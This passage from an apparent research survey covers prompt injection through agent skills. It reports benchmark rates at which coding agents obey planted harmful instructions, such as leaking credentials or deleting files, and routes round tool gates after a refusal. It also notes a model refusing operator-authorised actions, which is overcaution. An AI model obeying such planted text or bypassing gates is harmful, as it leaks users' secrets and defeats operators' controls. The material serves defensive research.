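A major product has failed to enforce a tool restriction, though no skill was involved. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. Meged used the configuration that Google recommended for automated work on untrusted input and found that Gemini CLI did not enforce one of the operator's restrictions when it ran a command. The resulting security advisory has the maximum severity score of 10. Meged was testing with permission, so this was not an attack in the wild either.

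The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has happened. The two studies that ran skills did so to see what the skills would do, and neither describes putting them in a restricted tier first. To recognise a bypass on a user's computer, an investigator would need a log showing which tier was in force, which skills were in the context and which tool made the change.

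## Evidence from experiments: how often models obey harmful instructions in skills

A skill made of prose can get past a trust tier only if the model follows its harmful instruction. In the note-taking session, the model would have to try the native file writer, be refused, and then use the file server's tool for the same job. The marketplace studies did not record this happening on a user's computer. But several research groups have put harmful instructions into skills, run agents with those skills in sandboxes, and counted how often the agents complied.

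### Compliance with harmful text

In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) added 71 harmful instructions to 23 otherwise legitimate skills. Thirty are instructions an agent should never carry out, such as deleting the user's files or encrypting them for ransom. The other 41 would be proper in some circumstances. The researchers paired the instructions with ordinary user requests to make 202 test cases, which they ran in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, each in an isolated container. A separate language model then judged from the shell history and the working files whether the agent had carried out the added instruction.

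Compliance with the plainly harmful instructions in a single run ranged from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Haiku's low figure may partly reflect generally weaker performance. It completed only about 65% of the users' own tasks in the tests of the other 41 instructions, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.5.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that place hostile material in skills or in the files around them, such as helper scripts, saved memories and configuration. Each of its 155 cases has its own program that checks for specific evidence of harm, such as leaked text in the finished document. Across nine pairings of harness and model, the attack success rate ranged from 15.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 50.3% for GLM-5.1 in Codex. Three runs of the same 60 cases with GPT-5.4 gave 25, 25 and 29 successful attacks, so the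 totals are fairly stable.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2027) got similar results in *TRUSS* when they ran the same 155 cases. Attacks succeeded in 38.7% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 46.5% with GPT-5.4, compared with 41.8% and 44.5% for Jin and colleagues. After Zhang and colleagues' system repaired the skills, 19.4% of the attacks still worked with GPT-5.5 and 29.7% with GPT-5.4.

Compliance depends on the harness as well as the model. Half of Jin and colleagues' attacks on GLM-5.1 succeeded in Codex, but only a third did in Claude Code. *SkillAttack* (Duan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Skill-Inject attacks in OpenClaw, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 17% of the plainly harmful instructions, compared with 46.3% in the original Claude Code tests. The two teams used different judges, which may explain part of the gap, but a refusal rate measured in one harness is a poor guide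 to the rate in another.

Many SkillSafetyBench attacks rely on things that the attacker in the note-taking example doesn't control. To see how much this mattered, Jin and colleagues removed the supporting files from 60 cases and kept any harmful content in the skill's own text. Successful attacks on GPT-5.4 fell from an average of 26.3 to 15, so the skill's text alone was enough in a quarter of the cases.

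Models also often completed the user's task even when the attack succeeded. GPT-5.5 in Codex fully completed the task in 66 runs, and the attack succeeded in 23 of them. A user who checked only whether the task was done would have had no reason to investigate those 23 runs.

Two higher figures from this literature do not measure how often agents obey a harmful skill when the user is honest. Duan and colleagues report success rates of up to 93% on skills with planted instructions, but the attacker also wrote the user's request and had up to five rounds to improve it. A trust tier for skills does not address a hostile user of this kind. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) assembles 3,944 malicious skills to test detection programs, and reports that 75.8% of the prompt-injection skills generated for it passed a check in a running agent. A skill passed if the agent either carried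 out the attack or recognised and refused it, and the researchers' system rewrote failed skills up to three times. The 75.8% therefore measures how easily the researchers could produce test samples.

Guo and colleagues' detector results are more directly relevant to tiers because they affect which skills a reviewer would promote. The best detector built for skills found 98.4% of the skills with harmful code but did far worse on skills with harmful prose.

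Researchers constructed most of the attacks in these benchmarks instead of taking them from real skills, as *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) points out. A real attacker could tune an instruction to one task and one harness, and Schmotz and colleagues expect that this would raise the success rate considerably. The benchmarks also tested older models. Those with full results in Skill-Inject date from mid-2025 to December 2025, those in SkillAttack from September 2025 to about March 2026, and those in SkillSafetyBench from December 2025 to spring 2026. The percentages therefore don't show how models released since mid-2026 would behave.

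### Instructions whose harm depends on the task

The note-summariser's text might tell the model to share the finished summary with the team through a collaboration service. Schmotz and colleagues use almost the same example. This is ordinary good practice if the notes are about internal documentation, but the same instruction causes a leak if they contain passwords or confidential files.

Such an instruction is dual-use, and whether a model should obey it depends on facts outside the skill, including what the notes contain, who is on the team and what the organisation allows. A reviewer who reads the skill before anyone installs it has none of these facts. A tool gate receives little more information, because the tool's name is the same in harmless and harmful calls and the arguments may look similar.

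The researchers used the system prompt to supply the missing facts for the 41 instructions of this kind. One version of the prompt authorised the action, such as a backup to a named server, another forbade it, and a third contained no policy. The table shows how often each model carried out the instructions.

| Model | Released | No policy | Action forbidden | Action authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
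| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 37.4% | 41.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 36.7% | 33.1% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 64.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | November 2025 | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |
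| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |

(The paper's prose gives a range of 41% to 79% for the condition without a policy, which conflicts with these figures from its table of full results.)

A model that applied the policies perfectly would score 0% when the action was forbidden and 100% when it was authorised. The widest gap between the two columns, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, is under 30 points. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out authorised actions less often than forbidden ones, and in one published reply it described the authorisation as part of an attack. The operator had approved the action, though an attacker might well write such a text. A low compliance rate can therefore come from a model that refuses too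 much, and it doesn't show that the model can tell a leak from a legitimate request.

Trust tiers have the same difficulty. A tier that blocks the collaboration service prevents the skill from doing a legitimate part of its job, but with a tier that allows the service, only the model's judgement prevents a leak. Limiting who may receive the summary would help more than denying more tools.

### Warnings in the prompt

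A harness can also try to influence that judgement, as Zeph does with its notice that a skill is in quarantine. None of the experiments tested a notice that labels a specific skill as untrusted, but two tested something similar.

The Skill-Inject policy that forbade an action lowered average compliance across the eleven models from 42.5% to 30.3%. It lowered GPT-5.2's compliance from 30.2% to 6.5% but did not lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The policy had an advantage over a quarantine notice because it described the kind of action the skill would request. Its disadvantage was that, in the published example, the prohibition came right after a sentence stating that some actions might seem ambiguous but were necessary.

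An attacker can weaken such a warning by adding one sentence to the skill's description, which the harness loads at startup. When the researchers did this, average compliance under the operator's prohibition rose from 26.1% to 43.7% for three of the models, close to the 46.8% measured with neither the prohibition nor the added sentence.

Jin and colleagues tested more general guidance by instructing GPT-5.4 in Codex to distinguish the user's request from untrusted instructions in skills and files. Successful attacks fell from 25 to 18 out of 60. All three runs without the guidance had more than 18 successful attacks, so the effect is probably real, though the researchers report only one run with the guidance. Fully completed tasks also fell, from 20 to 15.

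A quarantine notice seems unlikely to do better than these. It is a general warning about a skill that doesn't identify which instructions are harmful, and the user still expects the model to follow the rest. A notice is easy to add and may prevent some harm, but a harness can't rely on it to enforce a tier.

### Harmless skills that cause harm together

In the experiments described so far, the harmful instruction was in a skill or its files. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of skills with no harmful instruction in either. In their simplest example, one skill loads settings, including passwords and access keys, from a file on the user's computer. The other sends whatever data it receives to a web address. Each is useful and accurately described, but together they can send the user's keys to an outsider.

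The researchers describe the problem formally. Let C(s) be the set of capabilities of a skill s, and let G(s) be the set of all ordered sequences that use some or all of these capabilities, each at most once. For two skills used together, the sequences draw on C(s₁) ∪ C(s₂). The sequences that neither skill makes possible alone are

E = G(s₁ ⊕ s₂) \ (G(s₁) ∪ G(s₂)),

where ⊕ means using the skills together. If both skills are safe separately, every harmful sequence must be in E, and a reviewer who examines one skill at a time never considers E.

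E grows quickly. If two skills have two capabilities each, all different, each skill alone allows 2 + 2 = 4 sequences. Together they allow 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64, of which 56 are new. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, so it shows that separate review can miss harm but not how often it does. It also treats capabilities as belonging to skills, although in most harnesses the model could already read files and contact websites before it loaded either skill. The pair gives the model a reason to do both in the same task.

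To measure how often this leads to harm, the team searched 4,000 public skills for pairs with complementary functions. They chose 560 pairs, 70 for each of eight kinds of harm, such as leaking credentials, installing a persistent backdoor or destroying files. They ran the pairs in OpenClaw, in a sandbox with fixed tools and permissions, and counted a success only if the harm occurred there, not if a reply merely described it.

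Unmodified pairs of skills caused the intended harm in 27.9% of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, and in 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini, a model from July 2024. The researchers then had a program use results from earlier runs to revise both skills so that their functions fitted together better. The revisions added about 42 tokens on average, and the rates rose to 73.8% and 32.1%.

Those rates depend heavily on the user's request, which the researchers wrote to help connect the two skills. In the credentials test, the user asked the agent to review the settings file and then use the second skill to run a simple connection test with an outside address. The user had not asked it to send the keys, so sending them was a real failure. In the backdoor test, however, the user asked the agent to register a script to run automatically, which is most of what the researchers counted as harm.

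The team also compared ways of choosing pairs, using a request with no such help. Complementary pairs caused harm in 17.0% of trials and random pairs in 3.1%. The rate for random pairs is a better guide to how often a user might encounter harm by accident. Complementary pairs reached 52.3% after revision, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that success under this kind of request is low.

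Zhou and colleagues also give their attacker more control than the one in the note-taking example, who writes one skill and hopes that somebody uses it. Their attacker chooses both skills and writes the request, and in the stronger version also revises both skills. To do this to a stranger, an attacker would probably have to publish two skills and persuade the same person to install them.

Three security scanners examined each skill separately and passed about 98% of the originals and between 92% and 97% of the revised versions. The same kind of review, if used to assign trust tiers, would also pass most of these skills. In Zeph, a user could check two of them, find nothing wrong and promote them, and the gate would then permit every tool for both.

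Narrower tiers might not prevent the leak. Suppose the settings loader's tier permits only file reading and the sender's tier permits only web requests. A gate that checks each call against the tier of the skill that prompted it would allow both the read and the request that sends out the keys. A harness that permits only what both tiers allow would block both calls while both skills are in use. But if the loader has finished and the harness no longer counts it as active, only the sender's tier applies, and the keys are still in the context. To prevent the leak, the harness would have to restrict later calls according to what the model has already read.

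This study also includes newer models than the benchmarks do. The researchers tested five models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8, and found consistent differences between them across all eight kinds of harm. They attribute these differences mainly to how well each model connects the functions of two skills over several steps. If they are right, more capable models may be more vulnerable to this problem unless they also become better at refusing.

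### What the tests imply for a tool gate

None of these experiments put a skill in a low trust tier and measured whether the model bypassed that tier's restrictions. The table shows how close each experiment came to that test.

| Study | Tool gate | Notice in the prompt | With and without external tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmotz and colleagues | None based on a skill's trust | Action forbidden or authorised | Not compared |
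| Jin and colleagues | Session-wide rules, in one test | General safety guidance, in one test | Not compared |
| Duan and colleagues | None based on a skill's trust | Not tested | Not compared |
| Guo and colleagues | None based on a skill's trust | Not tested | Not compared |
| Zhou and colleagues | Fixed permissions, no tiers | Not tested | Not compared |

In Jin and colleagues' one test of guardrails, the guardrails did not reduce the number of successful attacks. The test ran GLM-5.1 in Claude Code with protections that included deny rules, checks before tool calls, and scans for secrets and injected instructions. Attacks succeeded in 20 of 60 cases with the guardrails, compared with 19 without them. The guardrails blocked eight calls across six cases, but the attack still succeeded in four of those six.

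Those four cases are the closest experimental match to the note-taking session. The published totals don't show whether the model achieved the same effect through another tool or caused the harm in a step unrelated to the blocked call. The guardrails also mainly caught openly destructive commands, so they were weaker than a gate designed to block the effects a tier forbids.

The compliance rates apply most directly to harnesses that remove denied tools from the model's list. If the native file writer were removed but the file server's remained, the model would never receive a refusal and could still write files. For a tier with that gap, the compliance rate of the same model in the same harness is a reasonable first estimate of how often the tier would fail.

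A gate that leaves the tool in the list but refuses the call is harder to assess, because the model might stop after the refusal or look for another route, as coding agents often do when a command fails. Researchers could test this fairly simply by running the same quarantined skill with and without a connected file server and recording how often the model makes a second attempt after the first refusal.

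### Refusal as an access control

Some evidence supports the view that better training will solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in SkillSafetyBench, and GPT-5.2 complied about half as often as the closely related GPT-5.2-Codex in the Skill-Inject tests without a policy. So training can make a large difference, and newer models may well refuse more. Refusal also doesn't require a list of dangerous tools, and it can stop a harmful use of a tool that the gate has to permit.

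The difficulty is that an access control has to work every time, and an attacker can keep trying. If the model complies with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model obeys a harmful instruction 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). To keep that chance below 1%, the compliance rate would have to be about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The lowest rate for forbidden actions in the Skill-Inject results is 2.9%.

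Real attempts are not fully independent. Schmotz and colleagues put each plainly harmful instruction at five different places in a skill and counted how often at least one placement worked. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was 19.4%. The model complied in 15.9% of single runs, so if attempts were independent, at least one of five would have succeeded about 58% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of instructions and different judges, but it suggests that the model mostly refused the same instructions wherever they appeared.

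This protects users less than it might seem to, because an attacker can try different instructions. Suppose 2% of possible instructions always work on a certain model and the rest never do. Repeating a failed instruction 50 times would be useless, but an attacker who tries 50 different instructions, chosen at random, again has a 64% chance of finding one that works, and that one would work against every user of the model. The attacker can test the instructions privately before publishing the skill.

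The expected number of victims also grows with the number of users. If 10,000 people each run a harmful skill once and the model complies 2% of the time, the expected number of victims is 200, whether or not the attempts are independent. By contrast, a gate that permits no tool capable of writing files prevents all file writes, however many attempts there are, as long as its code works and its list of tools is correct.

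Refusal by the model is more useful for calls that a tier has to allow. If the note-summariser may share its summaries, the gate will allow the call even if the notes contain a password. A model that catches half of such leaks prevents half of the harm. This is a real gain because the gate stops none of these leaks, although the same rate would be poor for a gate.

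## Evidence from tested defences: tying tool access to the skill behind a call

A tool gate is more useful if it can restrict an untrusted skill without restricting the user's other work. Some researchers attach a list of permissions to each skill. Others label text by its source and use the labels to decide which calls may run. A harness can also move the untrusted skill into a separate agent, or put the whole agent in a sandbox. Of the systems described here, only the two that analyse or restrict individual skills have test results on skills. The others were tested on hostile data, such as emails and web pages.

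### A permission list for each skill

ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024, came with a manifest listing the operations the model could request. Li and colleagues call plugins the only widely deployed extension mechanism whose manifest limited what an extension could do.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) brings a similar manifest to skills, modelled on the one in every Android app. It lists capabilities, which are kinds of action such as reading a file or posting to a website. For each one, it states whether SkillGuard should allow the action, ask the user or deny it. Constraints can narrow an entry to certain folders or exclude certain commands. A manifest for the note-summariser might look like this, with illustrative capability names:

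```json
{
  "permissions": [
    { "capability": "file.read", "effect": "allow",
      "constraints": { "resource_scope": ["notes/"] } },
    { "capability": "file.write", "effect": "confirm",
      "constraints": { "resource_scope": ["notes/summaries/"] } }
  ]
}
```

SkillGuard checks each call just before the harness runs the tool. It first maps the tool's name to a capability, using a table written for each agent product. It then looks in the session's policy for an entry that covers the capability and fits the call's arguments. If no entry does both, the call runs only if the user approves it.

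SkillGuard gives shell commands a second check because one command can do many things. A small read-only agent examines the command and any script it starts, then lists the capabilities they need. In one test, a skill for editing Word documents contained a planted instruction to run a "backup" script that would have sent the document to an outside server. The skill's manifest did not list posting to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

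Translating tool names into capabilities could close the coverage gap. The native file writer and the file server's writer would both count as file writing, so a rule against one would cover the other. But someone has to enter the server's tools in the table correctly. SkillGuard also has a general category for registered tools, including MCP tools. If the file server's writer were in that category, a skill with permission to use external tools might be able to use the writer too.

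*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* gives each tool several labels instead of one. The email-sending tool, for example, is labelled as having an external object, an "execute" action and moderate sensitivity. A rule can then forbid a kind of effect without naming any tools, though a mislabelled tool could escape the rule.

When a skill loads, SkillGuard adds its permissions to the session's policy and checks every call against the combined policy. Each entry can record which skill it came from, but the calls carry no such record, and SkillGuard does not work out which skill a call belongs to. Apart from explicit denials, the session therefore permits anything that at least one loaded skill may do. If the user also loads a skill that may write anywhere in their folders, the note-summariser's harmful instruction can use that permission.

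The manifest format has an optional field for a trust tier from 1 to 4, but the checks that Pan and colleagues describe do not use it. Who writes the manifest matters more, because a malicious author would declare whatever the attack needed. In the tests, two researchers wrote the manifests after examining the harmless version of each skill. For an untrusted skill, the harness or a reviewer would have to supply the manifest.

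### How well SkillGuard worked

Pan and colleagues took 50 test cases from Skill-Inject, the benchmark of harmful instructions added to legitimate skills, and ran them in three coding agents. Attacks that blended in with the skill's ordinary text succeeded in 53 of 150 runs without SkillGuard and in 31 with it. For more blatant attacks, the number of successful runs fell from 55 to 27. The table combines both kinds, with 100 runs per agent in each column.

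| Agent and model | Successful attacks without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 | 45 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 36 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 3 |

Some attacks still worked because they needed only permissions the skill had good reason to hold. One had an email skill forward the whole inbox to an outside address, which takes the same permissions as sending an ordinary message. Limiting who the skill could email would have helped. Another had the document skill replace politically sensitive words, which permission lists cannot stop because editing words is the skill's job.

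The researchers consider their figures a lower bound on SkillGuard's effectiveness, because the tests automatically approved every request covered by a manifest, and a careful user might have refused some of them. But two researchers wrote the manifests with access to a clean copy of the skill. Few users will have manifests prepared this way, so real results could also be worse.

The users' own tasks succeeded in 108 of 124 runs without SkillGuard and in 100 with it. The entire loss was in Codex, where successes fell from 40 to 32 out of 41. SkillGuard also increased token use by about a quarter on average. Claude Code finished 43% sooner, but Gemini CLI took 42% longer and Codex 92% longer.

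The time differences give some evidence about what agents do after a refusal, which the compliance experiments left open. Claude Code tended to stop, while Codex made a new plan and Gemini CLI tried again. Pan and colleagues do not report how often a second attempt achieved the forbidden effect through another tool. Still, two of the three agents kept going after the gate blocked a call, as the attack in the note-taking session requires.

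### Rewriting a skill to fit the request

A permission list stays the same whatever the user asks for, but an action can be reasonable for one request and excessive for another. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill called deep-work, which tracks periods of concentrated work. If the user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also tells the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram and to collect network settings and command history. Sending the report might be reasonable if the user had asked for it.

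SkillScope considers only sensitive actions, such as sending data or running a command. It counts such an action *a* as over-privileged for a request *p* if

¬Auth(a, p) ∨ Unnec(a, p),

where Auth(a, p) means that the request authorises the action, and Unnec(a, p) means that the agent could complete the task without it.

To apply this definition, SkillScope first breaks the skill's text and scripts into separate actions and links each one to the sentence or line of code it came from. A language model then writes user requests that should trigger each suspicious action. SkillScope runs the skill twice for each request, once as written and once without the action, and a model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeded without it. Finally, SkillScope rewrites the skill to add a condition to the action, such as sending the report only if the user asked.

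SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills in a hand-labelled set of 200, and wrongly flagged 6 of the others. It then rewrote the 95, and the number of over-privileged actions they led to across the test requests fell from 472 to 54. The rewritten skills also worked in four commercial agents, where 27 to 38 of the original 279 over-privileged actions still occurred.

All 249 legitimate tasks could still be completed after the rewrite, but only 144 could when the researchers deleted the over-privileged actions outright. This suggests that a tier that forbids an action for every request may prevent many legitimate tasks. The analysis used about 47,000 tokens per skill, but a marketplace would need to run it only once for each version.

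The evaluation appears to have reused the requests from which SkillScope derived the conditions, so SkillScope may do worse on unfamiliar requests. The bigger limitation for a trust tier is that the main safeguard is a sentence in SKILL.md. Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes overlooked the new condition in a long text.

For the note-summariser, SkillScope would probably find that changing an unrelated file is unnecessary for a summary, and would add a condition. Neither file writer would run if the model followed the condition, but the gate would still forward the call to the file server if the model ignored it. SkillScope also can't add conditions to instructions on a web page that changes after the analysis. Its findings might be more useful to a reviewer writing a permission list, which a gate could then enforce.

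### Tracking where text came from

A group at Microsoft built FIDES, which labels all the data an agent handles as trusted or untrusted. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine labels by the rule

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted,

so anything the model produces after reading untrusted text is also untrusted. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against that tool's policy. A tool with serious consequences, such as one that makes a payment, may require that the decision to call it came from a trusted context.

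The researchers first tested this rule on a simple agent that keeps everything in one context, which makes the rule close to the low-water-mark rule. They used GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Tasks | No restrictions | Restricted after reading untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% |
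| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |

The researchers planted hostile instructions in the data. After excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks against the unrestricted agent and none against the restricted one.

FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. It stores the text in a variable, and the model can pass the variable's name to a tool without reading the contents. If the task depends on the contents, a second model with no tools can read them and return a limited answer, such as yes or no. FIDES also stopped every attack, and it completed 8% more tasks than the simple restricted agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

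CaMeL, another system from 2025, separates plans from data more thoroughly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model writes the plan as a restricted Python program, based only on the user's request. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. A policy checks those tags before each tool call. A second model can extract information from untrusted text, but that text can't change the plan.

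*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) splits the agent into a trusted agent that handles trusted data and a less privileged agent that handles the rest. The trusted agent receives only an identifier in place of untrusted data, and a guardrail intervenes when that data is about to affect a privileged operation.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, limits the agent to calls that suit the task, whatever text prompted them. A language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tools and arguments, and Progent blocks any call that does not match the list. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the list, and a separate logic program checks whether a change would permit anything new. Progent automatically applies changes that only remove permissions, but changes that add permissions need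 approval.

| System | Benchmark | Result with hostile data |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% |
| Progent | Agent Security Bench | Attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | AgentDojo | No successful attacks; tasks completed securely rose from 27.8% to 55.7% |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | AgentBench OS | No successful attacks; tasks completed securely rose from 2.6% to 67.8% |

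### Giving these systems a skill

None of these results shows how the systems would handle a malicious skill. Kim and colleagues exclude supply-chain attacks, a category that would normally include a harmful skill from a marketplace. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that FIDES and CaMeL assume attackers control only outside data. Neither system therefore covers malicious instructions in a source it trusts.

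Suppose a harness that uses FIDES loads the note-summariser. If the harness labels the skill as trusted, the skill's text can direct any tool call and FIDES offers no protection. If the harness labels the skill as untrusted and hides its text in a variable, the main model never reads the instructions and the skill does nothing. CaMeL has a similar problem because it writes its plan before reading the skill, so the skill can't contribute steps to the plan.

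The harness could instead label the skill as untrusted but let the model read it. The whole context would then become untrusted, and tools with serious consequences would need approval. The model could still read the notes and summarise them in its reply. Both file writers would fail the policy check, if someone had given the file server's writer the right policy. As under the low-water-mark rule, the restriction would last as long as the context did.

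This would be a real quarantine tier, but the losses in banking and Slack suggest how much it could disrupt the user's other work. The harness also loads the description of every installed skill at startup, so under strict labelling, one quarantined skill's description would make the session untrusted before the user had typed anything. To avoid this, the harness would have to leave out the descriptions of quarantined skills and let the user load those skills by name.

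FIDES's second model offers a neater solution for the note-summariser. The main model could pass it the skill's text and the notes without reading either, then save the result where the user asked. The instruction to alter another file would reach only a model with no tools. This could work for skills that turn one text into another, but not for skills that need to run tests or search a database while they work.

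Progent is easier to apply to skills because it does not require classifying their text as trusted or untrusted. If the user asked for a summary, Progent might permit only reading the notes. If the skill then led the model to propose adding a file writer to the list of permitted tools, that change would need approval. Without it, Progent would block both the native writer and the file server's writer. But if the user later asked for an edit, the list for that task would have to permit some writing. The skill's text might still be in the context and could influence what the model wrote, within the limits on the tool's arguments.

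### Approval fatigue

Several of these systems leave the hardest decisions to the user. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide. The agent finds a fake one containing a malicious command. Much like a harmful skill, the guide contains an outsider's instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. A prompt can alert the user to the command, but someone who needed a guide may not know whether the command is safe.

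Users may also stop reading prompts if they see too many. Kolluri and colleagues warn of this confirmation fatigue and measured how many approvals different designs require on AgentDojo. Their system, PRUDENTIA, adds to FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning. The figures below are for OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Design | Approvals across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
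|---|---|---|
| Ask before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Simple source tracking | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

Source tracking requires fewer approvals than asking the user about every call, because calls that satisfy the policy need none. But the researchers counted approvals without attacks, and they assumed that a person would stop harmful calls during an attack, which a tired user might fail to do.

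PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential tool. The user can approve ten calls or endorse the email once. Endorsing a skill would have much the same effect as promoting it to a trusted tier. This may suit a one-page skill that the user can read in full. With a long skill and several reference files, the user would be making one very consequential decision about text they probably hadn't read.

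A quarantine tier can avoid the problem by refusing forbidden calls without offering an override, as Zeph's repaired gate does. The user then can't approve a forbidden call by mistake, but the skill may not be able to finish its job.

### Separate agents with short tool lists

Kim and colleagues describe IsolateGPT as designed for applications that do not trust one another. A trusted agent divides the user's request into tasks, and each application has its own isolated agent. If an email application's agent unexpectedly requests the shell, the system warns the user and asks for approval. Kim and colleagues report that Prompt Flow Integrity did better than IsolateGPT on their combined measure of safety and completed tasks.

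A harness could use the same arrangement for skills, much as a Claude Code user can with a custom subagent. In the note-taking session, the main agent would start a second agent with the note-summariser's text and an allowlist of one tool, which reads the notes folder. The second agent would have no native file writer and no access to the file server.

The separate agent also makes attribution simple, because the harness can treat every call from that agent as the skill's without examining the model's reasoning. The summary that agent returns could still carry a harmful instruction, as with Claude Code's subagents, so the harness should keep treating it as untrusted. With FIDES's variables, the main agent could show the summary to the user without reading it.

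A common objection to a tier without external tools is that it makes many skills useless. In Pan and colleagues' sample of 1,260 skills, 784 had explicit instructions to use some kind of resource, and 80 of those mentioned registered tools, including MCP tools. By this count, refusing external tools would affect about one skill in sixteen. The true share is probably higher, because a skill can depend on an external tool without naming it. For example, the note-summariser's instructions are to read the notes, and some users keep their notes on a server.

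An allowlist that includes only some external tools can meet much of the objection. If the notes are on a file server, for example, the second agent could have the server's reading tool but not its writing tool. Somebody still has to choose the list, and the skill may fail halfway through if the user starts with too few tools.

### Operating-system sandboxes

An operating-system sandbox limits which files and network addresses a process can reach, whatever the tools are called. If the file server runs inside a sandbox that permits writing only to a summaries folder, it cannot alter any other file. A sandbox around the shell alone, like Claude Code's, would not stop it from doing so.

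A well-placed sandbox can't block every harmful use of the access it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of outgoing email. If the sandbox lets the agent send mail, hostile text can make the agent put private data in a plausible message. CaMeL could still block that message based on where the data came from. A sandbox on the user's computer also has little control over what a remote server does after accepting a request.

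A single sandbox around the whole agent limits damage but doesn't distinguish between skills, so the user's own edits face the same limits as the untrusted skill. A separate sandbox for the quarantined skill's agent would avoid this. Any tool server that agent uses would also need the tighter limits, since a server shared with the main agent may have the main agent's permissions.

### Which gaps each defence closes

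The table applies each design to the note-taking session. Except for SkillGuard and SkillScope, the entries are inferred from how the designs work, not from tests with skills.

| Defence | Coverage gap | Attribution gap | Persistence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard | Closed if every tool has the right capability and the manifest is sound | Open, because loaded skills share their permissions | Partly closed, since checks last all session but another skill can add permissions |
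| SkillScope | Open, because the model has to follow the added conditions | Links actions to text before use, but does not identify the source of a live call | Open, because the conditions are only text |
| FIDES, with the skill readable but untrusted | Closed if every tool has the right policy | Avoided by restricting all later calls | Closed within the session, and across sessions only if saved text keeps its label |
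| Progent | Closed if the permitted calls are safe together | Avoided by judging calls against the task | Partly closed, because a later task may permit the harmful call |
| Separate agent with an allowlist | Closed if the permitted tools are safe together | Closed, because the agent runs only that skill | Mostly closed, but returned text can carry instructions |
| Sandbox around the whole agent | Closed only for effects that the sandbox controls | Open, because all skills have the same limits | Avoided for those effects while the sandbox stays in place |

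None of these defences ensures that the note-summariser's output is faithful to the notes. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that hostile text can make even a model without tools return an empty summary. A skill could also tell the model to leave out an important decision. The user might then act on a misleading summary even though the agent made no forbidden call.
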